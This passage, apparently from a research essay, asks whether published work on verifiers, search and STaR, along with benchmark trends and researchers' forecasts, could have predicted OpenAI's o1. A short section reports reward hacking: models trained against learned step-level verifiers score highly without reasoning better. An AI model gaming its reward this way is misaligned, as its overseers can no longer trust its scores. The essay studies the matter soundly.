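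OpenAI's next major paper on verifiers, *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, came out in May 2023, 16 months before o1. It moved to the harder MATH benchmark and to GPT-4, and tested whether a verifier learns better from a judgement on every step than from a judgement on the final answer alone. GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions, and human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The team collected about 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions, concentrating on solutions that reached a wrong answer but fooled their best verifier.

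The resulting process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. Four steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.81. If one of the four drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17, so a single bad step gives the whole solution a low score even if the final answer is right. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, this verifier picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems.

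The step-level verifier's lead grew with the number of solutions per question. On 234 questions from recent school exams and competitions, with 100 solutions per question, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two verifiers learned from different training sets, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the step-level verifier also did better in smaller experiments with matched training data.

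Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed. They wrote that improving it with reinforcement learning was "a natural next step" that they had deliberately left out. For a forecaster, this was the most useful sentence in any of these papers. Ilya Sutskever, whom The Information linked to Q* six months later, was a co-author, and Hunter Lightman went on to work on o1. A reader who connected the paper with the leak in November 2023 could reasonably have guessed that OpenAI was training a model to reason, with some kind of verifier supplying the reward. However, researchers often describe what they haven't done as a natural next step, and the paper gave no sign of how well the reinforcement learning would work.

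The obvious obstacle to training step-level verifiers was the cost of human labels. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review published that December, put the benefit of step-level labels at about 8% and noted how much labour they had taken. Two months later, *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) tested a way to generate the labels automatically. The model continues a solution several times from each intermediate step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. By early 2024, researchers could train step-level verifiers without paying anyone to mark steps, and the published work seemed to be heading towards better and cheaper verifiers.

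### When a program can do the checking

Some fields don't need a trained verifier, because a programmer can run code against tests and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. The experiments published in the three months before o1 showed how well a fixed model could perform when its answers were easy to check.

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle in ARC-AGI, the benchmark behind ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A computer can run every candidate program on the examples and discard those that fail. Greenblatt reported solving about half of the public test puzzles he tried, more than twice what o1-preview scored on the public puzzles three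 months later. The comparison is loose, since Greenblatt also wrote elaborate prompts and had the model revise its programs, but an outsider with an older model had already beaten o1-preview's score by using more compute on each puzzle.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues published the most thorough study of repeated sampling, *Large Language Monkeys*, in July 2024. (The lead author is Bradley Brown of Stanford and Oxford, not OpenAI's Noam Brown.) They noted that Greenblatt had found accuracy rising in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of samples, and their own results were often close to this. Like the worked example above, they distinguished coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, from precision, which is how reliably someone can find the correct attempt.

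"Large Language Monkeys" reports results from up to 10,000 attempts per problem on four sets of maths and programming problems, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real faults in software projects. On SWE-bench Lite, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best published single-attempt system. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price.

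These figures rely on the benchmark's own tests to identify which attempts worked. A programmer fixing a new bug often has no such tests, so 56% is closer to a ceiling than to what a customer could expect. For about 11% of the problems, the tests also gave inconsistent results on the same code.

Extra samples improved accuracy little on maths problems when there was no automatic way to check the answers. For 128 problems from MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote at least one correct answer to 82.9% with 100 samples per problem and to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the right answer by majority vote, by a general-purpose reward model, and by a combination of the two. The largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

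They also checked by hand 105 solutions that had reached the right answer to grade-school problems, and found that over 90% contained sound reasoning, even on problems the model rarely solved. A verifier could therefore judge solutions by their reasoning. If the model had mostly been guessing, checking a solution might have been as hard as solving the problem.

In the same data, the simple formula fails when a model's chance of success varies between problems. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. With the same 0.02% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 86% in 10,000 attempts, according to the formula. The true figure was far lower because the model could sometimes solve a few of the problems and would never solve many others. Repeated attempts only help when a model has some chance of solving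 the problem, and a set of older models called Pythia solved none of the problems in this set even after 10,000 attempts.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found a similar limit in August, about a month before o1. The best way to spend a fixed budget of inference compute depended on how difficult the question was, and matching the method to the question was more than four times as efficient as writing many answers and keeping the best. On problems that a small model already solved some of the time, extra inference compute let it beat a model 14 times larger for the same total computation. They also wrote that little research had tried to understand how these methods scale. That was a fair description of the public literature, although OpenAI was weeks from releasing a product built on inference scaling.

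The result that most resembled o1 came from Google DeepMind on 25 July, 49 days before o1's release. Its system AlphaProof combined a language model with the AlphaZero algorithm and learned, by reinforcement learning, to write proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every line. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent of a silver medal. Some solutions took up to three days of computing. This was good evidence that reinforcement learning, a reliable verifier and a very large amount of computing per answer could together reach a high level in mathematics. But people had to translate the problems into Lean first, which made AlphaProof look like a specialist tool. Anyone who had used the result to guess which company would first release a general reasoning model would probably have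 picked Google rather than OpenAI.

### Searching over steps

Sampling wastes compute, because a solution that goes wrong in its first line is still generated to the end. Tree search tries to avoid this by checking partial solutions. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues) introduced a version for language models in May 2023, the same month as OpenAI's paper on step-level verification.

Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. The program works as follows:

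1. Ask GPT-4 to propose several possible first steps.
2. Ask GPT-4 to judge whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, with the options "sure", "maybe" and "impossible", and repeat the question three times.
3. Keep the five most promising partial solutions and discard the rest.
4. Repeat from there until all four numbers are used.

GPT-4 is both the generator and the verifier, and an ordinary program does the bookkeeping. No one trains anything.

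On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with a single chain of thought and 74% with the tree search. It solved 49% when it wrote 100 separate chains per puzzle and a puzzle counted as solved if any chain was right. The search used about 5,500 tokens per puzzle and the 100 chains about 6,700, but the search cost more ($0.74 a puzzle against $0.47). Around 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first step, usually three words long, which is why checking early helped so much.

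Yao and colleagues also tried small crosswords, where the search got 60% of the words right against 15.6% for a single chain of thought. When they removed its ability to backtrack and undo a choice, the figure fell to 20%. OpenAI's model later backtracked unprompted, but in *Tree of Thoughts* the surrounding program did the backtracking, and someone had to write that program for each kind of task.

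The method helped much less on ordinary problems. It raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90% on GSM8K, and from 82% to 83% on a set of questions that needed general knowledge. The large gains came on puzzles that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 was bad at them and search was likely to help. A sceptic in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the method was useful only for toy problems.

Other researchers copied more of AlphaZero. *Everything of Thoughts* (November 2023) used Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does, and trained separate networks to propose and evaluate steps. It trained them on 1,225 Game of 24 puzzles and tested on 137. Game-playing systems had improved in this way for years, so it was natural to expect language models to do the same. Press reports about Q* also encouraged this expectation, since many readers took the name as a reference to search algorithms.

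### Training on successful reasoning

Sampling and search both leave the model as it is and spend all the extra compute at the time of answering. The Stanford method that a Reuters source compared to Strawberry in July 2024 changes the model. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, published it in March 2022, 30 months before o1. It starts from a model that can write a chain of thought, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples:

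1. Have the model write its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer and discard the rest.
3. For the questions it got wrong, show it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. Keep the successful ones, without the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and start again with the improved model.

GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions when it reasoned before answering. It scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly, and a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger scored 73.0%.

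The link to reinforcement learning is explicit in the paper. Let x be a question, r the model's reasoning, ŷ its answer and y the correct answer, and give a reward of 1 when ŷ = y and 0 otherwise. The gradient, meaning the direction in which to adjust the model so as to raise the total expected reward J, is

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) × ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x) ]

The sum runs over the questions, and E is the average over the model's attempts. The term 1(ŷ = y) is zero for wrong answers, so wrong attempts contribute nothing and the update makes successful reasoning more likely. Discarding the wrong attempts in step 2 has nearly the same effect. Zelikman and colleagues described their method as an approximation to this objective and left closer study of the connection for later.

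With hindsight, STaR's idea was the most important in the literature, but the results published at the time gave little reason to think so. STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy on GSM8K from 5.8% to 10.7%, so a reader who looked up the paper after the Reuters report would have found a model that still failed about nine in ten grade-school math problems. GPT-J was tiny by 2024 standards, and Zelikman and colleagues expected better results from a stronger model but had not tested this.

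STaR also lacked o1's longer reasoning at inference. The trained model still wrote one short chain per question, and when its number of calculation steps differed from the human solution, it usually used fewer. The method did not reward longer reasoning, and the paper does not plot accuracy against inference compute. Another problem was that bad reasoning can lead to correct answers, particularly on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is right about one time in five. When the researchers sampled more varied attempts to get more training data, they collected more answers that were correct by luck, and the model got worse.

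*RL-STaR* (2024) lists several follow-ups that appeared in 2024. V-STaR kept the failed attempts and used them to train a verifier, which raised accuracy by 4% to 17% on standard code and maths tests, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Quiet-STaR trained a model to write a short internal thought alongside each token. Anyone following this work would have seen that people were pursuing the idea, though still with small models.

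### What the papers left open

| Work | Months before o1 | What judged the answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 41 | The rules of Hex | The same network plays better with a larger search |
| Cobbe and colleagues | 35 | A trained verifier | Gain similar to a model 30 times larger |
| Zelikman and colleagues | 30 | Known answers, during training | 72.5% on common-sense questions, against 73.0% for a model 30 times larger |
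| Lightman and colleagues | 16 | A verifier trained on single steps | 78.2% on 500 MATH problems |
| Yao and colleagues | 16 | GPT-4 itself | Game of 24 from 4% to 74% |
| Brown and colleagues | 2 | Unit tests | SWE-bench Lite from 15.9% to 56% |
| Snell and colleagues | 1 | A verifier trained on single steps | Can beat a model 14 times larger |

Almost every strong result came from problems where someone could check the answer. A forecaster who expected the same pattern from o1 would have correctly predicted large gains in mathematics and code and small ones in ordinary writing.

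The size of the gain was much harder to predict, because the papers mostly used compute differently from o1. They ran many short attempts side by side, or used an outside program to direct a search. OpenAI trained one model to write a single, much longer chain of reasoning. On the AIME, a majority vote over 64 samples added about four percentage points to GPT-4o's score, while o1 beat GPT-4o by 65 points with one attempt each. Someone extrapolating from majority voting in August 2024 would have expected a few extra points on that exam. A forecaster who assumed a perfect verifier would have predicted a much larger gain, but could not have said where the verifier would come from.

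It was also unclear what a developer should do next. STaR suggested training on successful chains of thought, and OpenAI's 2023 paper had mentioned reinforcement learning. But the more recent and more impressive results suggested better step-level verifiers and more elaborate search, and many researchers expected a reasoning model to combine verifiers and search. Even after o1 came out, *Scaling of Search and Learning* treated search as one of the main components needed to reproduce it.

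In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on a single chain of thought, with a program that checked the final answer and the format. DeepSeek did not score intermediate steps or run a tree search. The reward for a correct answer was close to the one in STaR's equation, but DeepSeek applied it to a far larger model and let the chains of thought grow longer.

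DeepSeek's researchers had tried both of the popular ideas and reported them as unsuccessful. They gave several reasons for dropping process reward models. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a given step is correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too expensive to scale. A model trained against a learned verifier also finds ways to get high scores without reasoning better (reward hacking), and retraining the verifier to prevent this complicates training. They did say that process reward models were good at choosing among finished answers.

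Their account of Monte Carlo tree search was similar. A language model has vastly more ways to continue a text than a chess player has legal moves. When they limited the number of branches the search could explore, the model got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depends on a model that can judge partial solutions accurately, which they found difficult to train.

Later researchers have mostly agreed about the reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) describes models exploiting flaws in process reward models, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues more generally that a learned verifier brings back a weakness that checking answers with a program had removed. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a mild form of the problem in 2021, when accuracy fell beyond 400 solutions. Reinforcement learning optimizes much harder against a verifier than choosing among a few hundred solutions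 does, so there was some public evidence that step-level verifiers might fail as a training signal. None of the pre-o1 papers discussed here tested this at scale.

DeepSeek's results can't settle what OpenAI did, since OpenAI's researchers may have made step-level rewards work. DeepSeek itself warned that the methods it had failed with might still produce good reasoning models. Verifiers and repeated sampling also remained useful at inference time, and OpenAI used both to get o1's highest AIME score. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) later compared strategies for spending inference compute on eight open models and found that none was best in every case.

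## Benchmark scores before September 2024

The published experiments showed what extra compute per answer could do in particular setups. Benchmark scores showed how fast commercial models were improving, whatever the cause, so a forecaster could extend the trend without knowing any developer's method. Whether that would have predicted o1 depends heavily on which scores the forecaster chose.

### Scores on four tests

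Microsoft researchers reported in March 2023 that an early version of GPT-4 scored 42.5% on MATH. Anthropic reported 60.1% for Claude 3 Opus a year later, and OpenAI reported 76.6% for GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That is a rise of 34.1 points in 426 days. Another 122 days at the same rate gives 86.4% on 12 September, within a point of the 85.5% scored by o1-preview, which OpenAI released to customers that day.

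This result depends on which GPT-4o score is used as the end point, though. With the 60.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o in September, the same calculation forecasts about 65%, and o1-preview scored 20 points above that. A forecaster in August had only the higher GPT-4o score and could not have known that OpenAI would use a lower one for comparison.

GPQA, a newer test, was released in November 2023, with a reported score of 39% for GPT-4. Its questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Anthropic reported 50.4% for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and 59.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June, both on the harder Diamond subset and with the model reasoning before it answered. A straight line from GPT-4's score, dated to that model's release, through Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reaches 63% on 12 September, when OpenAI announced o1. o1-preview scored 73.3% and o1 77.3%, both well above that line.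 But the usual comparison with GPT-4o exaggerates the jump, since o1 beat GPT-4o by 27 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 18.

Competition maths scores showed almost no trend to extrapolate before September 2024. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a qualifying round for the AIME. This was below the 37.5 points given for a blank answer sheet. Few developers had published AIME results, and OpenAI released GPT-4o's score alongside o1's, so hardly anyone was tracking the test on which o1 improved most.

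On ARC-AGI, o1-preview only matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been available since June 2024, so the benchmark shows no jump. o1-preview's score was a large advance only over OpenAI's earlier models.

### A scale that joins many tests

Any one benchmark can compare two models only while neither is close to zero or to full marks. Models improve quickly, so each test is useful for a short time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, joined about 40 benchmarks into one scale covering about 200 models. Epoch AI maintains it as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

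expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or index value. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure estimates the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

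Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4 at 125.8 on its release on 14 March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0 on 20 June 2024. The straight-line forecast takes three steps:

1. The index rose 4.2 points in 464 days, or 3.3 points a year.
2. From 20 June to 12 September is 84 days, or 0.23 years, which adds 0.8 points.
3. The forecast for the day of o1's release is therefore 130.8.

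o1-preview came in at 135.2, about 4.5 points above the line. OpenAI released a smaller model, o1-mini, on the same day, and it did slightly better, at 136.4. At the index's launch, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the length of task that a model could complete, according to Epoch AI.

Progress had visibly picked up in the spring, and a forecaster who gave more weight to recent months would have come closer. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 on 29 February 2024. A line from that model through Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises 11 points a year and reaches 132.6 on 12 September, which reduces the forecast error to under three points. But that rate is based on only 112 days and could easily have been a fluke.

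The values are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval is 114.6 to 132.7 for GPT-4 and 129.7 to 139.7 for o1-preview, so the forecast of 130.8, though an underestimate, falls within o1-preview's interval. The gap is probably real, because both o1 models scored higher than every earlier model, but its exact size is too uncertain to mean much.

Another measure of the jump is how long models without reasoning training took to catch up. In the version of the index that Epoch AI used in September 2026, o1-preview scores 135.8. The first record-setting model of this kind to reach that score was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 5 February 2025, 146 days after o1-preview. The stronger o1 scores 142.7, which no model in Epoch's non-reasoning group reached.

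These scores were not available in 2024, because Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. Epoch also refits all the models together when it adds new results, which has moved GPT-4 from 125.8 to 126.2 and o1-preview from 135.2 to 135.8. Examiners already used the same statistical methods to compare students who sat different papers, so someone could have built a rougher index in the summer of 2024. It would have forecast a score of about 130 to 133 and given no reason to expect a higher one.

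### The length of tasks that models complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR first published this "time horizon" in March 2025, so it too was unavailable before o1.

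In the figures Epoch collected, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18.7 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 3.5 in 464 days, or doubled about every 258 days. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 1.25 over the next 84 days.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Record by August 2024 | Trend extended to 12 September | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 42.5% | 76.6% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
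| GPQA | 39% | 59.4% | 63.1% | 73.3% |
| Epoch index | 125.8 | 130.0 | 130.8 | 135.2 |
| METR time horizon | 5.4 min | 18.7 min | 23.4 min | 22.2 min |

On METR's measure, o1-preview was slightly below the trend, and on MATH it was almost exactly on it. It was clearly above the trend only on GPQA and the index. METR's tasks require many steps with tools, while o1-preview improved mostly at answering hard, self-contained questions. The finished o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December, compared with about 30 on the old trend. But METR's interval for that model runs from 18 to 84 minutes, so a reader could not have been sure that the trend had changed.

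Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon are not fully independent measures. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the time horizon as a component of the index, and both rely heavily on programming. If the two trends had changed slope at the same time, one would not have fully confirmed the other.

### The claims of a plateau

In the spring and summer of 2024, many commentators thought progress was slowing. Gary Marcus, who had mocked the Q* reports, argued in April that language models were reaching a point of diminishing returns, citing the small gap between GPT-4 and the models that followed it. In June the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that developers were running short of training data and had begun to compete on smaller, cheaper models. In July Axios complained that OpenAI had shipped only GPT-4o since the Q* rumours.

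The later index gives their view some support. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped it for roughly a year. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. In the September 2026 version, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 after 352 days, but by only 0.3 points, a difference far too small for the data to confirm. Rival developers had caught up with OpenAI but had not passed it by much.

But by the time the claims were common, the flat stretch was ending. GPT-4 Turbo reached 127.6 in April, GPT-4o 128.8 in May and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 in June. In July OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model that scored 126.9, matching the flagship of sixteen months before. A chart of record scores doesn't show this kind of progress, because a cheaper model that only matches an earlier score sets no record.

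Benchmark scores also could not show whether the plateau arose because larger models had stopped performing better or because nobody had released a much larger one. Epoch's rough estimates of training compute favour the second explanation. They put GPT-4o at less than twice GPT-4's compute, whereas compute had grown a hundredfold between earlier generations.

The sceptics were only partly wrong. According to Epoch AI, record scores from models without reasoning training rose by about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025, while scores from the reasoning models that followed o1 have risen by 14 points a year. The older approach was still improving, but much more slowly than the new one. Marcus and the others wrongly treated the pace of the older approach as the pace of the whole field.

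### The bend that Epoch found afterwards

Epoch later concluded that the rate of progress had almost doubled starting on 8 April 2024, five months before o1. This acceleration would have been an excellent warning if forecasters could have seen it at the time.

Epoch took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a single date:

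index = h + b₁(t − c) before the date c

index = h + b₂(t − c) after it

Here t is time, h is the height at which the lines meet, and b₁ and b₂ are the speeds before and after the bend. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and chose the one that gave the smallest squared errors. The speeds were 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration in its headline. The 8.3 points are much higher than the 3.3 in the forecast above because they include the fast gains of 2022.

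Dating the bend requires an estimate of b₂, the slope after it. That takes several records from after the bend, and in August 2024 there were hardly any. Epoch also excluded candidate dates in the first and last tenth of the period, because a line through one or two points can have almost any slope. The method therefore cannot detect a bend in the most recent data.

The time needed to detect a change in the speed of progress depends on how many models are released and how sharp the change is. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in speed and could detect it reliably within two to three months. If the real change had begun on 8 April, detection would have come in June or July, before o1. But the simulated data had one clean break, and the scores of models released that spring did not follow that pattern.

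Epoch's own records reproduce its two speeds, with the two lines meeting at 129.4 on 8 April. The second line passes through 130.9 on the day OpenAI released GPT-4o and 132.5 on the day Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both models scored about 2.5 points lower. It reaches 136.0 on 12 September, very close to the scores of o1-preview and o1-mini. Progress among the models released between April and September had not sped up as much as the line suggests. The steeper line has to start in April because it must meet the first line and still be high enough in September to match the o1 models.

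A misdated entry in the data also made the bend appear earlier. Epoch's table gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024, which made it the record-holder that summer. The September 2026 version lists two releases of that model separately. The May release scores 127.2, and an update released on 24 September, twelve days after o1-preview, scores 132.7. Replacing the misdated entry with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and repeating the fit moves the bend about four weeks later, to early May, so the requirement that the lines meet explains more of the gap than the error does.

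Epoch's interval for the date is wide, from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and ends before o1's release. The same analysis of METR's time horizons found a smaller acceleration, 40%, and dated it to October 2024, just after the release. The two measures put the change on opposite sides of o1, which is a good reason not to treat either date as a finding about what happened in April.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped the requirement that the two lines join. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the rest. A pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, performed best on three of the four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. The reasoning line was two to three times steeper, with a one-off jump between the two. Several smooth accelerating curves did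 nearly as well, so this does not prove that o1 caused a sudden step, but it suggests that the April date came from forcing the lines to join.

### What a trend line leaves out

By 2024, the best models were scoring near the maximum on the most widely quoted tests. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation reported that Stanford's AI Index, published that April, found many common benchmarks were quickly becoming obsolete, and Epoch AI puts the usual life of a benchmark at one to three years. Under the index formula, the same improvement in a model raises its score less on a test where it is already near the maximum. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.2, but one has a difficulty of 120 and the other 140. A model that improves from 130 to 140 goes from 88% to 98% on the easier test and from 12% to 50% on the harder one, a gain nearly four times as large.

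o1 gained less than three points on MMLU but 65 on the AIME. Anyone who followed MMLU because it had the longest and best-documented history would have been using one of the tests least sensitive to the change.

Developers also usually reported a model's scores at one low-computation setting, with a single answer to each question. This hid the higher scores that models could already reach with more computation, though it seemed harmless until o1 because most users ran models that way. GPT-4 had reached 78.2% on MATH problems with Lightman and colleagues' verifier in May 2023, and ordinary single answers took another year to come close. In May 2024 Google reported that a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics scored 80.6% on MATH with one attempt and 91.1% when a second model chose from 256 attempts.

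A chart of the best MATH scores, regardless of compute used, would have shown 78% in May 2023 and 91% in May 2024, so o1's 94.8% would have looked like the next small step. But the chart would not have shown that o1 needed only one attempt, which made the result practical for customers. Greenblatt's June 2024 ARC-AGI result with GPT-4o belongs on a similar chart. A forecaster who collected these high-compute scores would have known that the models could do more than the standard tables showed, particularly in mathematics and code.

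The change of setting also affects the later index. Epoch's table lists o1 at its "high" setting and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, next to older models that had no such option. Part of the jump in the chart comes from extra spending on each question. Neither the index nor the benchmark tables of 2024 adjust for cost.

The deepest problem is that a trend line reflects the average effect of developers' past methods and has no variable for a method not yet used in a product. Epoch can now point to several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and models that write out long reasoning. Even a careful fit to scores from before September 2024 would include none of them.

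The trend also did not indicate where the gains would fall. On Epoch's fourth measure, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best and reasoning models brought no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but also notes that it had only about a year of earlier data. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

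A forecaster could have given a range to allow for surprises, but a range based on past scatter only allows for surprises as large as earlier ones. Epoch's later fit to the non-reasoning models gives about 132.6 for mid-September 2024, with a 90% chance that the next record would fall between roughly 127 and 138. That range is as wide as about a year and three-quarters of ordinary progress, and o1-preview falls inside it. The full o1 was the first model clearly outside the range. It scored 142.7, while the top of the range was about 139 when OpenAI made o1 available to software developers on 17 December 2024.

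## Public predictions by researchers, commentators and forecasters

Public predictions can describe a new method before any product uses it, when trend lines don't yet reflect it. From early 2023, several well-known researchers said publicly that language models would improve a great deal if they used more compute on each answer. After the Q* leak that November, other writers tried to work out what OpenAI had built, and forecasters put probabilities on questions about it. Almost no one both described the method and gave a date or a number for it.

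### Researchers who wanted models to think for longer

The earliest clear statement came from Noam Brown, who later helped to build o1, 581 days before its release. Brown was then at Meta's research lab and had built the first program to beat top players at no-limit Texas Hold 'Em poker. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), a podcast interview of 9 February 2023, he pointed out that developers were scaling up training and model size while the cost of inference stayed fixed, and he thought extra computation at inference time could bring "huge, huge gains". Researchers had already done this in poker and Go, but with techniques specific to each game, and nobody had a general version.

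Brown predicted what would happen if somebody found a general method, but not who would find it or when. His prediction may also have come too early for anyone to act on. According to the notes to a later interview with him, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, this kind of reasoning could only have worked after GPT-4, which OpenAI released a month after the Imbue interview. If so, STaR's poor maths scores in 2022 may be due more to the small model the researchers used than to the method.

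After OpenAI hired Brown later in 2023, he posted that he would look for ways to make the self-play and reasoning methods from his game research "truly general". He wrote that inference might become 1,000 times slower and more costly, but that people might accept this for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The journalist Timothy B. Lee quoted the posts in Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* and dated them to June 2023, about 15 months before o1's release.

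These posts were a better warning than the interview because they publicly tied the idea to a developer. OpenAI had hired a specialist in inference-time search, and he intended to generalise it. The cost estimate was far above Ord's factor of about 30 for a later reasoning model and matches only o1's AIME run with 1,000 samples per problem.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had similar ideas but put more emphasis on search. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode released on 26 October 2023, Legg said that language models would need to search through possibilities to solve problems creatively. His example was a famous move by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo estimated that a human player was unlikely to make the move, then found by searching ahead that it was very good. Legg doubted that any system would truly go beyond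 its training data without powerful search.

He came closer to describing o1 when discussing safety. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that current models were "blurting out the first thing" and that he wanted a system that reasoned step by step about its options before choosing one. But he was describing how to make a model behave ethically, so a listener interested in capabilities could easily have missed the connection.

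Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2024 that his company was working on putting planning mechanisms like AlphaZero's on top of language models. He mentioned chaining lines of reasoning together and using search to explore them. The two men described half the method fairly well, but anyone relying on their interviews would have expected Google to develop it first.

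Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI at the time, reached a much larger audience with an introductory video. Willison (2023) recommended it in *23rd November 2023*, a blog post published that day, 294 days before o1. In the slides, *Intro to LLMs*, Karpathy (2023) borrowed psychology's distinction between System 1, which answers instantly, and System 2, which works things out. People use the first for 2 + 2 and the second for 17 × 24. He said language models had only a System 1, and he wanted them to "convert time to accuracy". OpenAI later plotted almost exactly this relationship in a chart of AIME accuracy against inference compute.

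Karpathy also described how AlphaGo first learned by imitating expert players and then improved by playing itself, with a reward for winning. He thought the main obstacle to doing the same with language was the lack of a reward criterion, since no rule determines whether an essay is good. On a slide about what a language model would be able to do "in a few years", he listed thinking for a long time and improving itself in domains with a reward function.

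That short list covered both parts of the method and implied the right range of domains, since a program can supply the reward in mathematics and code. It was wrong about the date, as o1 came out less than ten months later. It was probably also wrong about the form the method would take, since his slides illustrated System 2 with a search tree and cited Tree of Thoughts.

### Aschenbrenner's test-time compute overhang

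The most detailed prediction was *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. It made a case for expecting AGI by 2027. Lawfare gives its publication date as 4 June, 100 days before o1's release.

Much of his argument concerns "unhobbling", his term for simple changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He cited METR tests in which systems built on the same GPT-4 base model went from 5% on a set of agent tasks to 20% after OpenAI's original post-training, and to nearly 40% with better post-training and tools. He wrote that one remaining limitation was that models mostly answered without reasoning first.

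Aschenbrenner estimated how much more thinking was possible by treating each token as a word of internal monologue. A person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, he assumed, and works 40 hours a week:

| Tokens a model can use coherently | Equivalent human effort | Extra inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds (ChatGPT in 2024) | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 times |
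| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 100 times |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 1,000 times |
| Millions | Several months | 10,000 times |

In September, OpenAI advised allowing o1-preview about 25,000 reasoning tokens for a suitable prompt, which equals 250 minutes of thought on this scale, or a little over four hours. This was an allowance, not typical use, but it was already two rows down the table.

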